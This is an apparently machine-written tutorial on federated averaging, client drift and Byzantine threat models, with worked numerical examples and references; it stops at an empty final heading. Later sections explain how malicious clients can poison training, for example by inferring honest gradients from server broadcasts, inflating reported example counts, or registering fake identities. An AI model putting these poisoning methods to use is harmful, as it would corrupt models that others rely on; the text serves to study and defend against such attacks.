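# Federated averaging and Byzantine clients: how distributed training is formulated and what its attackers are assumed to do

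## Training one model on many machines

Federated averaging trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines, such as phones. Each machine trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server averages the results into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. Under the Byzantine threat model, some machines may send the server anything at all, because they have broken down or because an attacker controls them. Federated averaging comes from numerical optimisation and the threat model from the design of fault-tolerant computers, and understanding why they conflict requires some knowledge of both fields.

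### Parameters, loss and gradient

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012 had about 60 million of them, according to the survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016). The loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over a collection of examples small. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

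A model with one parameter, w, is enough to show the arithmetic. It predicts y as wx, and its loss on an example is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient of that loss with respect to w is x(wx − y). Here are four examples, with w starting at 1.

| Example | x | Correct y | Prediction at w = 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | −6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
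| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |

The average gradient is −3. With a step size (also called the learning rate) of 0.1, w moves to 1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3, and the average loss falls from 2.125 to about 1.34. Further steps take w towards 2.2, the value that fits the four examples best.

With millions of examples, a full pass over the data for every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to work by Robbins and Monro in the 1950s, instead uses one randomly chosen example per step. If the draw is B, w moves to 1.6; if it is C, w stays at 1. Neither matches the full gradient step, but the gradients from the four possible draws average −3, so the single-example gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full one. As a compromise between using one example and using all of them, the algorithm can average the gradients of a small random set, called a minibatch, before each step. The minibatch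 of A and B gives −4, and that of C and D gives −2.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* illustrates the advantage of sampling with the example of a data set made of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient takes ten times as much computation on the larger set and contains no new information, while SGD does the same work on either. But near the best value of w, the gradients of different examples point in opposite directions, and with a fixed step size SGD keeps fluctuating. The remaining error depends on the variance of the gradient estimates, so it is useful to reduce that variance if doing so takes little computation.

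### The parameter server

Many machines can supply the reduction. Li, Andersen and colleagues, in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, described an arrangement for jobs with up to a petabyte of training data and models of a billion to a trillion parameters. Each machine holds part of the data. It computes a gradient on that part and pushes it to the server, which combines the gradients and updates the parameters; the machine then pulls the new parameters and starts again. The machines never talk to each other. (In that system a group of server machines divides the parameters among its members, but the theory treats the group as one server.)

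Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gave the version that most later work on Byzantine failures builds on. Training proceeds in synchronous rounds. In round t the server broadcasts the current parameters w_t, each of m machines returns a gradient estimate g_i, and the server applies some function to the estimates and takes a step. In ordinary practice that function is the average:

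w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m)/m

where η is the step size. Papers on data centres call the machines workers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who took the arrangement to mobile phones, call them clients. If one client holds examples A and B and another holds C and D, they return −4 and −2. The server averages these to −3 and moves w to 1.3, exactly the step that a single machine with all the data would have taken. McMahan and colleagues call this scheme FedSGD, and they weight each client's gradient by its number of examples, n_k, where the clients hold different amounts. Federated averaging differs in that each client takes several steps of its own before it reports.

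Averaging the clients' estimates gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. Suppose each of m clients returns an independent, unbiased estimate of the same gradient with variance σ². The sum of the estimates has variance mσ², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m². The average therefore has variance σ²/m, and it is still unbiased. In the example above, the gradient of a single randomly drawn example has variance 5 around its mean of −3. If five clients each draw one example, their average has variance 1. With a hundred clients, the variance is 0.05, and the typical error is about 0.22, compared with about 2.2 for one client.

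A larger minibatch gives the same benefit. *Parallel SGD* (2016) describes machines that average after every step as statistically equivalent to one machine whose minibatch has as many examples as there are machines. On one machine, a minibatch m times larger needs m times the computation, which roughly cancels the gain, but m clients do that computation simultaneously. For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point) and well-chosen step sizes, *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) shows that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to σ²/(mT) instead of σ²/T, so doubling the number of clients halves the number of rounds needed to reach the same error.

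All of this depends on properties of the estimates that the server cannot check. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) formally assume that each honest client's estimate is unbiased for the gradient on that client's own data, that its variance is at most σ², and that different clients' estimates are independent. These assumptions cover only honest clients, but the averaging formula gives every client the same weight.

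### Clients whose data differ

An estimate that is unbiased for one client's data can be biased for the data of all clients combined. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if every client's examples are independent draws from one common distribution, as when an engineer shuffles a data set and deals it out at random to the machines in a data centre. Data on phones are non-IID. For example, when a keyboard app learns to predict the next word, one owner may write full sentences with commas while another uses abbreviations and switches between two languages, so the text on either phone is a poor sample of what all users type.

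McMahan and colleagues distinguish IID from non-IID data through the loss. Let F_k(w) be the average loss on client k's n_k examples and F(w) the average over all n examples, so that F(w) is the sum of (n_k/n)·F_k(w) over all K clients. If the examples were distributed among clients uniformly at random, the expected value of F_k(w) would equal F(w) for every client. In the non-IID setting this equality does not hold, and F_k can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to F. They also note that some people use a phone app far more than others, so n_k varies widely, and that availability differs between groups of users. Speakers of American and British English, for example, tend to charge their phones at different hours, so a round in the middle of the American night may contain an unrepresentative mix of clients.

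If each client trained alone, the one with examples A and B would settle on w = 2.6 and the one with C and D on w = 1.8. At the joint optimum of 2.2, the first client returns a gradient of −1 and the second returns +1. The gradients point in opposite directions even though both clients are honest and have used all their data. They average to zero, as they should at the optimum, but only because both clients took part. If the server threw out the second client as an outlier, it would end up with a model that suits only the first.

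Honest clients therefore disagree partly because of sampling noise, which shrinks as each client uses a larger minibatch, and partly because of non-IID data, whose effect remains however many examples a client processes. Ruan and colleagues start from a common measure of the second effect, the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, with an assumed upper limit of G². This measure equals 1 in the example. They then let the limit grow with the size of the overall gradient, because a fixed limit fails even for some simple least-squares regressions. They care about this spread because it makes malicious updates harder to tell apart from honest ones. Early work on robust training mostly assumed it away by taking the data to be IID.

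### Crashes and Byzantine faults

Large training jobs fail often. Li and colleagues collected three months of logs from one cluster at a large internet company and found that 7.8% of machine-learning jobs of around 100 machine-hours failed. For jobs of around 10,000 machine-hours, the rate was 24.7%, though only 77 jobs were that large. Jobs usually failed because a machine had disappeared or the cluster had reassigned it to another job.

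Crashes are comparatively easy to handle because the server can set a deadline and detect which clients have sent nothing by then. In the scheme of Blanchard and colleagues, the server enters a zero for each of those clients. If the client with C and D crashes, the server averages −4 and 0, and w moves to 1.2 instead of 1.3, which is slower progress but still in the right direction. If the same client keeps running and returns +10, nothing in the message shows that the value is wrong, so the server includes it. The average becomes +3 and w moves to 0.7, away from the optimum.

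The second kind of fault is named after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, computer scientists at SRI International. They imagined generals whose army divisions are camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors. Lamport later explained that he used a story because stories get problems noticed, and that he first made the generals Albanian but changed them after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

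In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor may do anything, including telling different people different things. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. The first hears "attack" from the commander, but hears from the second that the commander said "retreat". One of the two is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues showed that when generals can send only unsigned messages, no procedure works unless more than two-thirds of them are loyal. They were thinking of computer hardware. A faulty input unit, for instance, can put a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. They allowed for both random malfunction and deliberate disruption by a person, and modern usage still includes both. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) places Byzantine faults at the general end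 of a scale that also includes crashes, omissions (no response to some inputs) and timing faults (a response that comes too early or too late).

Clients send updates only to the parameter server, so a client cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, and the clients do not have to agree among themselves. The two-thirds threshold from the Byzantine generals problem therefore does not carry over. As in that problem, a Byzantine client can send a message with arbitrary content.

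### Why replication does not fit

The classical remedy for faulty machines is replication. Lamport and colleagues wrote that, apart from using components that never fail, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. In state-machine replication, the general form of this method, every copy starts in the same state and applies the same inputs in the same order, so all the working copies produce identical outputs and a copy whose output differs is faulty.

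Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying state machine replication to SGD and rejected both. In the first, the machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update from it. The sample has to be sent to every machine, and every machine repeats the same heavy calculation. Averaging the results also gains nothing, because the average of m identical gradients has the same variance as one gradient. Outvoting f faulty machines takes 2f + 1 copies of each calculation, so tolerating ten requires 21 machines to do the work of one. On phones, the examples would also have to leave their owner's device, which federated learning was designed to avoid.

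Alternatively, the machines could compute on different data and agree only on which update to apply. This takes less computation but does not protect against Byzantine participants. Honest gradients from different data differ, so there is no identical output to vote for, and the machines cannot tell whether the agreed update came from real data or from a Byzantine participant. Replication is still useful for the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume to be reliable and which is otherwise a single point of failure. The server still has to work with m client updates that differ even when honest, up to f of which may be arbitrary.

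Unlike a malfunctioning client, an attacker has a goal. Bouhata and colleagues mention preventing convergence and steering the algorithm to a value the attacker chooses. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants training to fail or the model's accuracy to drop on inputs generally. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a model that works normally except on certain chosen inputs, where it gives a wrong answer the attacker has picked.

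## How federated averaging works

In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round, and training can take hundreds or thousands of rounds. This is slow on phones, where the main constraint is communication rather than computation. To reduce the number of rounds, McMahan and colleagues had each client train for a while on its own data before reporting. This method is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

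### The objective

FedAvg tries to minimise the joint loss F(w) from the previous section, which weights each client's own average loss F_k(w) by its share of the examples:

F(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) · F_k(w)

The weights n_k/n make every example count equally, so a client with 500 examples has ten times the influence of a client with 50. No machine holds all the data, so none can compute F(w) directly, and the server can only combine what the clients send.

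### From averaging gradients to averaging models

When all K clients take part, the server's step in FedSGD is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · Σ_k (n_k/n) · g_k

where g_k is the gradient of F_k at w_t. The weights add up to one, so w_t can move inside the sum:

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k/n) · (w_t − η · g_k)

Each bracket is the model that client k would have after one step along its own gradient. Averaging the models after one step therefore gives the same result as averaging the gradients. In the earlier example with four data points, the two clients had gradients of −4 and −2 at w = 1. With a step size of 0.1, they would move their own copies to 1.4 and 1.2. The average is 1.3, the same value we got by using the averaged gradient.

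In the second form, each client can repeat its local step several times before the server averages, which is how McMahan and colleagues arrived at FedAvg. The equivalence ends at the second local step, because client k then computes its gradient at its own new model instead of at w_t. With several local steps, FedAvg is therefore a different algorithm from gradient descent on F, and the guarantees for gradient descent do not automatically apply to it.

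### The algorithm line by line

Three settings control the amount of work. C is the fraction of clients that train in each round, E is the number of passes (epochs) each makes over its own data, and B is the minibatch size. The server starts from an initial model w_0, and each round has six steps.

1. The server sets m = max(C·K, 1), the number of clients for this round. With C = 0 it uses a single client.
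2. It picks a random set S_t of m clients and sends them the current model w_t.
3. Each of these clients splits its examples into batches of size B.
4. For each batch b, the client replaces its model w with w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ∇ℓ(w; b) is the average gradient over the batch. It goes through all its batches E times.
5. The client returns the resulting model, w_{t+1}^k.
6. The server sets w_{t+1} = Σ_{k in S_t} (n_k/n_S) · w_{t+1}^k, where n_S is the total number of examples on the sampled clients.

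Client k takes u_k = E·n_k/B local steps per round. With 600 examples, E = 5 and B = 10, it takes 300 steps. With E = 1 and all the local data in one batch, it takes one step, and the algorithm is FedSGD. A client with more data gets a larger weight in step 6 and takes more steps in step 4, so its model moves further from w_t.

In earlier versions of the paper, step 6 of the pseudo-code mistakenly summed over all K clients with weights n_k/n, although only m of them had trained. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, interpreted this to mean that every client outside the sample contributes the old model w_t. On that reading, if ten out of a hundred equally large clients train, the shared model moves only a tenth of the way towards their average. The January 2023 revision of *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* restricts the sum to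 the sampled clients and notes the error.

The corrected weights always add up to one, but they can still distort the objective when clients differ in size. Suppose there are two clients, with 100 and 300 examples, and one trains in each round. The server picks each client half the time, and that client's model replaces the old one. The smaller client therefore has half the influence, although it holds only a quarter of the data. Li, Yang and colleagues analysed two schemes that avoid this. In one, the server picks clients with probability proportional to n_k and takes a plain average. In the other, it picks them uniformly and gives client k the weight (K/m)·(n_k/n), so the weights add up to one only on average.

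It is often convenient to describe what a client returns as an update, the difference Δ_k = w_{t+1}^k − w_t. Step 6 then becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ_{k in S_t} (n_k/n_S) · Δ_k

which has the same form as FedSGD, with Δ_k in place of −η·g_k. Some variants multiply the sum by a separate server step size. In plain FedAvg that step size is 1.

### Why averaging networks is not absurd

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), averaging the parameters of two models gives a model whose loss is at most the average of their losses. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. For example, the non-convex loss (w² − 1)² is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1, but 1 at their average, w = 0. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of two networks could in general produce an arbitrarily bad model.

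They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained two small networks on separate random samples of 600 images each, for 20 passes, which is roughly when the networks began to overfit. The average of the two networks was bad when they had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The second case applies to FedAvg, because every client starts each round from the same w_t. However, the experiment covered only particular networks, so it doesn't guarantee that averaging will help in general.

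### The 2017 experiments

McMahan and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, none with more than about five million parameters. Their most detailed comparison used MNIST with 100 clients, 600 images per client and ten clients per round. For the IID version, they shuffled the images before dividing them among the clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. The table gives the number of rounds a convolutional network (a standard type of network for images) needed to reach 99% accuracy on test images.

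| Algorithm | E | B | Local steps per round | Rounds, IID | Rounds, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | 1 | all | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| FedAvg | 5 | all | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 50 | 12 | 65 | 600 |
| FedAvg | 20 | all | 20 | 234 | 672 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 10 | 60 | 34 | 350 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 50 | 60 | 29 | 334 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 50 | 240 | 32 | 426 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 229 |
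| FedAvg | 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

On IID data, every FedAvg setting needed fewer rounds than FedSGD, and the setting E = 5, B = 10 cut the number from 626 to 20. On non-IID data, the same setting cut it only from 483 to 229, and three of the eight FedAvg settings needed more rounds than FedSGD. Fewer rounds can still require more computation. With E = 5, each round makes five passes over the sampled clients' local data, so the 20 rounds on IID data take 100 passes, against 626 for FedSGD, and the 229 rounds on non-IID data take 1,145, against 483.

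The round counts are optimistic for all the methods, because McMahan and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each setting, usually from 11 to 13 values, and recorded the best accuracy reached so far. A run that reached 99% and later fell below it still counted as having reached 99%.

They also varied the number of clients per round. With E = 5, B = 10 and non-IID data, training took 956 rounds with one client per round, 206 with ten, 200 with twenty, 261 with fifty and 97 with all 100. Using more than ten clients therefore helped little until all 100 took part.

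Non-IID data did not always slow FedAvg down. For a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role a client, 1,146 in all. FedSGD took 3,906 rounds to reach 54% accuracy, and FedAvg took 41. When they shuffled the lines and divided them evenly among the clients, the improvement was smaller: FedSGD took 2,488 rounds and FedAvg took 192. They suspected that the difference came from a few roles with many lines, for which long local training was especially useful. In their largest experiment, on public social-network posts grouped by more than 500,000 authors, FedAvg reached 10.5% accuracy at predicting the next word in 35 rounds, and FedSGD took 820. In that experiment, five local epochs did slightly worse than one.

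With a fixed learning rate and a very large number of local epochs, E, FedAvg levelled off or diverged on the Shakespeare model but showed no significant slowdown on the MNIST network. All the clients in these runs were honest, so a stalled or diverging run is not in itself evidence of an attack.

### Client drift

Two clients with one parameter are enough to show what goes wrong. They have equal amounts of data and these losses:

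F_1(w) = ½(w − 1)²  and  F_2(w) = (3/2)(w + 1)²

Training alone, client 1 would reach w = 1 and client 2 would reach w = −1. The joint loss is the average of the two clients' losses. Its gradient is 2w + 1, so its minimum is at w = −0.5. The minimum is closer to client 2's value because client 2's loss rises three times as steeply.

From w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one local step takes client 1 to 0.1 and client 2 to −0.3. The average is −0.1, the same as one gradient step on the joint loss. But if each client trains to its own minimum, they return 1 and −1, and the average is 0. Every later round also gives 0, because the average then depends only on where the two minima are, not on how steep the losses are.

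An intermediate number of local steps gives an intermediate error. If both clients take u steps of size 0.1 in every round, the model settles at (0.7^u − 0.9^u)/(2 − 0.7^u − 0.9^u).

| Local steps per round | w after one round from 0 | Where w settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.160 | −0.457 |
| 5 | −0.211 | −0.340 |
| 20 | −0.060 | −0.064 |
| Until convergence | 0 | 0 |

FedAvg with five local steps does better than FedSGD, which takes one, for the first five rounds. FedSGD overtakes it in the sixth and goes on to the true minimum at −0.5. If FedAvg starts at that minimum, five local steps take client 1 to about 0.11 and client 2 to about −0.92, and the average is about −0.40. FedAvg moves away from the best model even though neither client has made an error and the gradients contain no noise.

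Each client's model moves towards that client's own optimum, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. The server's model therefore moves towards the average of those optima, which in general is not the optimum of the average loss. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) attributes drift to bias, because the expected gradient on a client's data differs from the gradient of F at the same point. The effect grows as the data become more heterogeneous or the clients take more local steps. Sun, Li and Wang (2021) note in *Decentralized Federated Averaging* that a client's update after several steps is a biased estimate even of the gradient on its own data at the model it started from. Drift also occurs in the version they study, where there is no server and clients average with their neighbours.

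Different data do not always cause this error. In the earlier four-point example, the clients' own optima were 2.6 and 1.8, and the joint optimum was 2.2, halfway between them. Both losses had the same curvature, so averaging would have given the right answer even after full local training.

Drift also makes honest clients' updates differ more. In the two-client example, once training settles, the updates are +0.15 and −0.15 with one local step per round, and about +0.55 and −0.55 with five. Any method meant to detect false updates by their distance from the others has to allow for this larger spread.

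### What the convergence theory says

Early analyses mostly assumed IID data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, says this assumption almost never holds in practice but is a useful baseline because it simplifies the mathematics. Without assuming IID data, Li, Yang and colleagues proved that the error of FedAvg on smooth, strongly convex losses falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of local steps each client takes. Their result holds even when only some clients take part in each round, but it requires the learning rate to shrink over time.

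They measure how far the data are from IID by

Γ = F* − Σ_k (n_k/n) · F_k*

where F* is the lowest value of the joint loss and F_k* is the lowest value of client k's own loss. In the two-client example each client can reach a loss of 0 alone, but the best joint value is 0.75, so Γ = 0.75. Their upper limit on the error grows with Γ, with the sampling noise and with (u − 1)², where u is the number of local steps per round. The last term vanishes when u = 1.

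The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy then has roughly the form a·u + b/u + c. The term b/u falls as clients take more local steps per round, while a·u rises because of drift, so the number of rounds is lowest at some intermediate value of u. The constants depend on quantities that nobody knows before training, such as Γ, so in practice engineers have to find this value by trial.

A fixed learning rate η can keep FedAvg from reaching the optimum. Li, Yang and colleagues constructed a regression problem on which FedAvg ends up at a distance from the optimum at least proportional to η(u − 1), even when the clients use exact gradients. The two-client example behaves the same way. With five local steps, the model settles 0.16 from the minimum when η = 0.1 and 0.015 from it when η = 0.01, but the smaller rate takes many more rounds.

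Adding clients also speeds up training less on non-IID data than on IID data, where doubling their number can halve the number of rounds. In the non-IID analysis, the error depends only weakly on m. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that a server can sample a small share of the clients without slowing convergence much, which also means it doesn't have to wait for slow ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that better analysis alone cannot remove the slowdown. For any limit G² on the spread of the clients' gradients, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg with two or more local steps has an error of at least order G²/R² after R rounds, even with exact gradients and every client taking part. On these losses, FedAvg needs about ten times as many rounds to make the error a hundred times smaller, whereas the number of rounds FedSGD needs grows only with the logarithm of the desired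 accuracy. The lower bound describes the worst case, and the Shakespeare results show that FedAvg can do much better on real data.

Most of these theorems assume strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Karimireddy and colleagues also give upper bounds for non-convex losses, but no matching lower bound. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) still describes the effect of non-IID data on FedAvg as not fully settled.

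### Corrections for drift

The simplest remedy is for clients to do less local work as training goes on. McMahan and colleagues suggested this after seeing the Shakespeare runs level off, and *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (2023) later analysed it. With a fixed learning rate η and strongly convex losses, the error falls in proportion to 1/T down to a remainder proportional to η, much as in ordinary SGD on one machine.

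FedProx instead adds a penalty to each client's loss that grows with the squared distance from the model the server sent. In the two-client example, suppose that the penalty is ½(w − w_t)² and that each client trains to the minimum of its penalised loss. The model then settles at −0.2, which is better than 0 but still well short of −0.5. A stronger penalty would bring it closer to −0.5, but the model would move less in each round.

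SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step. Client k keeps a vector c_k, called a control variate, that estimates its own gradient, and the server keeps the average c of these vectors. The local step becomes

w ← w − η · (g_k(w) − c_k + c)

The client subtracts c_i, an estimate of its own gradient, and adds c, an estimate of the average gradient across all clients. In the two-client example, the gradients at w = 0 are −1 and 3, with an average of 1. If c_1, c_2 and c have these values, the first corrected step takes both clients to −0.1. The second takes client 1 to −0.19 and client 2 to −0.17, which average to −0.18. Two rounds of FedSGD reach the same point, while uncorrected FedAvg with two local steps reaches −0.16. At w = −0.5, accurate control variates cancel each client's gradient, so both clients stay there.

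Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. They sorted the data by label, so that clients had very different examples, and then repeated the test with either 10% or all of each client's data drawn at random. The model was logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

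| Method | Local epochs | Sorted data | 10% random | All random (IID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| FedProx | 5 | over 1,000 | 794 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

More local epochs made FedAvg steadily worse on fully sorted data but much better with just 10% random data, so the harm seems to be concentrated in the extreme cases. SCAFFOLD was slower than FedAvg in only one of these tests, with ten local epochs on IID data, where it needed seven rounds and FedAvg six. FedProx was tested with a single fixed penalty strength, and Karimireddy and colleagues say that tuning could improve its results. They also trained a small neural network for 1,000 rounds on sorted data, where SCAFFOLD reached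 80.1% accuracy, FedAvg 78.7% and FedSGD 76.6%. FedAvg therefore beat FedSGD on sorted data, where it had lost on the convex problem. They asked for much larger experiments before anyone drew conclusions from this.

SCAFFOLD clients must store c_k between rounds, and each message carries a control variate as well as a model. *An Alternating Minimization Algorithm for Federated Sparse Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) keeps the correction but avoids sending it separately, because each client computes it from the model the server broadcasts and its own stored average gradient. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) proves that SCAFFOLD regains the speed-up from adding clients when the gradients are noisy. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting* (2025) groups SCAFFOLD with other drift corrections and notes that penalties like the one in FedProx can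 also count as corrections.

Other remedies change what the clients share. Giving every client the same small set of examples makes their models diverge less, but requires some data to leave the place where they were collected. In federated distillation, the shared model learns from the knowledge in the local models, which can work better than averaging parameters when the clients' data differ strongly.

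### What the server takes on trust

All of these methods assume that clients follow the instructions. In FedAvg, the server sends a client a model and gets another one back. It does not receive the client's examples, batches or intermediate steps, so it cannot check whether the returned model came from E epochs of training. Drift makes checking harder, since an honest client with unusual data can return a model far from everyone else's. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, would hide even the individual models from the server.

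The weights also depend on what the clients report. The server needs n_k for step 6, and because the data never leave the phone, the client has to supply the number. Suppose ten clients with 600 examples each take part in a round and one of them reports 60,000. Its weight rises from 10% to about 92%, even if it hasn't altered its model. A server can cap n_k or weight all clients equally, but it then gives up the objective in which every example counts the same.

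In SCAFFOLD, clients also send a third item, the change in their control variates. The server averages these changes and sends the result to every client it samples, so a client that reports a false change would alter the direction of honest clients' local steps.

McMahan and colleagues knew that a deployed system would have clients that never respond and clients that send corrupted updates, but they put both problems outside the scope of their paper.

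## What a Byzantine client is assumed to know and do

A researcher must fix a threat model before proving anything about corrupted updates. The threat model specifies what the attacker can send, how many clients it controls, what it knows, when it acts and which machines are trusted. Papers that use the word "Byzantine" can differ on most of these points.

### Any vector at all

In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, m − f honest clients return independent, unbiased estimates of the gradient in each round, all drawn from the same distribution. The other f clients are Byzantine and can return any vectors. Their vectors can depend on the honest updates, as if the Byzantine clients saw every honest update before choosing their own. The server treats a missing update as a zero vector, so the model also covers clients that send nothing.

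Blanchard and colleagues say that, in practice, Byzantine behaviour can come from stalled processes or from a skewed division of the data among the machines. The second cause is awkward for federated learning, because an honest phone with unusual data then counts as Byzantine.

### At most f of m

Robust aggregation rules generally take f as an input, so an engineer has to choose it before training, usually without any way to measure it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule can be robust only if f is less than half of m. Suppose five of ten clients return −3 and the other five return +3. The right answer is −3 if the first five are honest and +3 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right.

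In a data centre, the same m machines usually take part in every round, so f is fixed. In federated learning, the server draws m clients at random from a much larger population, so the number of malicious clients varies between rounds. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients, the expected number of malicious clients is four, which satisfies the condition. But the number follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of drawing five or more is about 37% in a single round and about 99% at least once in ten rounds.

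| Malicious share of the population | Chance that at least 5 of 10 clients are malicious, one round | Same, at least once in 100 rounds | Chance that at least 50 of 100 clients are malicious, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.15 | under 0.000000001 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.96 | under 0.000000001 |
| 30% | 0.15 | over 0.999 | 0.00002 |
| 40% | 0.37 | over 0.999 | 0.03 |

Larger samples help a great deal, but f still has to be set well above the average number of malicious clients per round. If 10% of the population is malicious and the server samples 100 clients per round, that average is ten, but f has to be about 25 to be 99% sure that the bound holds in all of 1,000 rounds.

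Sampling mostly just delays a lone attacker. If one of 100 clients is malicious and the server draws ten per round, it draws the attacker with probability 0.1 in each round. Over 100 rounds, the probability of drawing the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99997. The server therefore cannot assume f = 0 just because attackers are rare. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) add in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that clients keep updating a federated model after it has converged, so a malicious client always has another chance of being selected.

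These figures are for a server that draws clients uniformly. In one scheme that Li, Yang and colleagues analysed, the server instead picks clients with probability proportional to n_k, the number of examples, which each client reports itself. If 99 clients truthfully report 600 examples each and one falsely reports 60,000, the server picks that client in about half of all draws.

### Fake identities

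The bound f counts updates, whereas an engineer can reasonably guess the number of hostile people or devices. The two numbers differ when one attacker registers many clients, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists it beside Byzantine and poisoning attacks as a threat that defences must address.

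An attacker who adds s fake clients to K honest ones controls a share s/(K + s) of the population. With a million honest clients, 250,000 fake ones make up 20% and a million make up half, where no robust rule can give any guarantee. An attacker who can create identities freely can exceed any assumed value of f.

Registering fake accounts can take little effort. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. In federated learning, an attacker can run fake clients in emulators or virtual machines, as Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) describe in *XFED*. They expect identity checks, where a system has them, to catch many of these clients.

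Identity checks make f meaningful again because they make each additional client harder to create, but the guarantee then depends on whoever admits the clients. The checks also don't make admitted clients honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that training should use only cryptographically signed data from known sources, but note that genuine users also have reasons to mislead a recommendation system that decides what other people see.

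### What the attacker knows

Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest clients propose. An attacker with this knowledge is usually called omniscient. For example, an attacker needs to know the sum of the other updates to make the average exactly equal a chosen value.

An ordinary client doesn't see the others' updates, but it can infer something about them from the server's broadcasts. In the earlier example with two clients at w = 1, the honest client returns −4, the attacker returns +10 and the model moves to 0.7. The attacker sees this move. With a step size of 0.1, the average gradient must have been 3 and the sum 6, so the attacker can subtract its own +10 and find that the other client sent −4.

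Farhadkhani and colleagues base an attack on this calculation. The attacker assumes that the other clients' gradients will have the same total as last round, and picks the gradient that would then move the model to its target. If the target is w = 0, the attacker sends +18. The honest client sends −4.75 this round, because its gradient changes with w, so the model ends up at about 0.04. The attacker needed only the learning rate, two successive models and its own last message. The estimate would be less accurate in FedAvg, because the server draws different clients each round and the attacker may miss many rounds.

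Papers also assume various levels of knowledge between omniscience and what a single device knows. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker knows the current parameters and the aggregation rule but does not see the honest examples. It estimates the honest gradients from a separate data set with the same distribution. Mouri and colleagues distinguish full knowledge, in which the attacker can read the code and data of all clients, from partial knowledge, in which it can read only those of the clients it controls. They also separate attacks designed for a particular aggregation rule from those designed without knowing the rule.

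### Whether attackers work together

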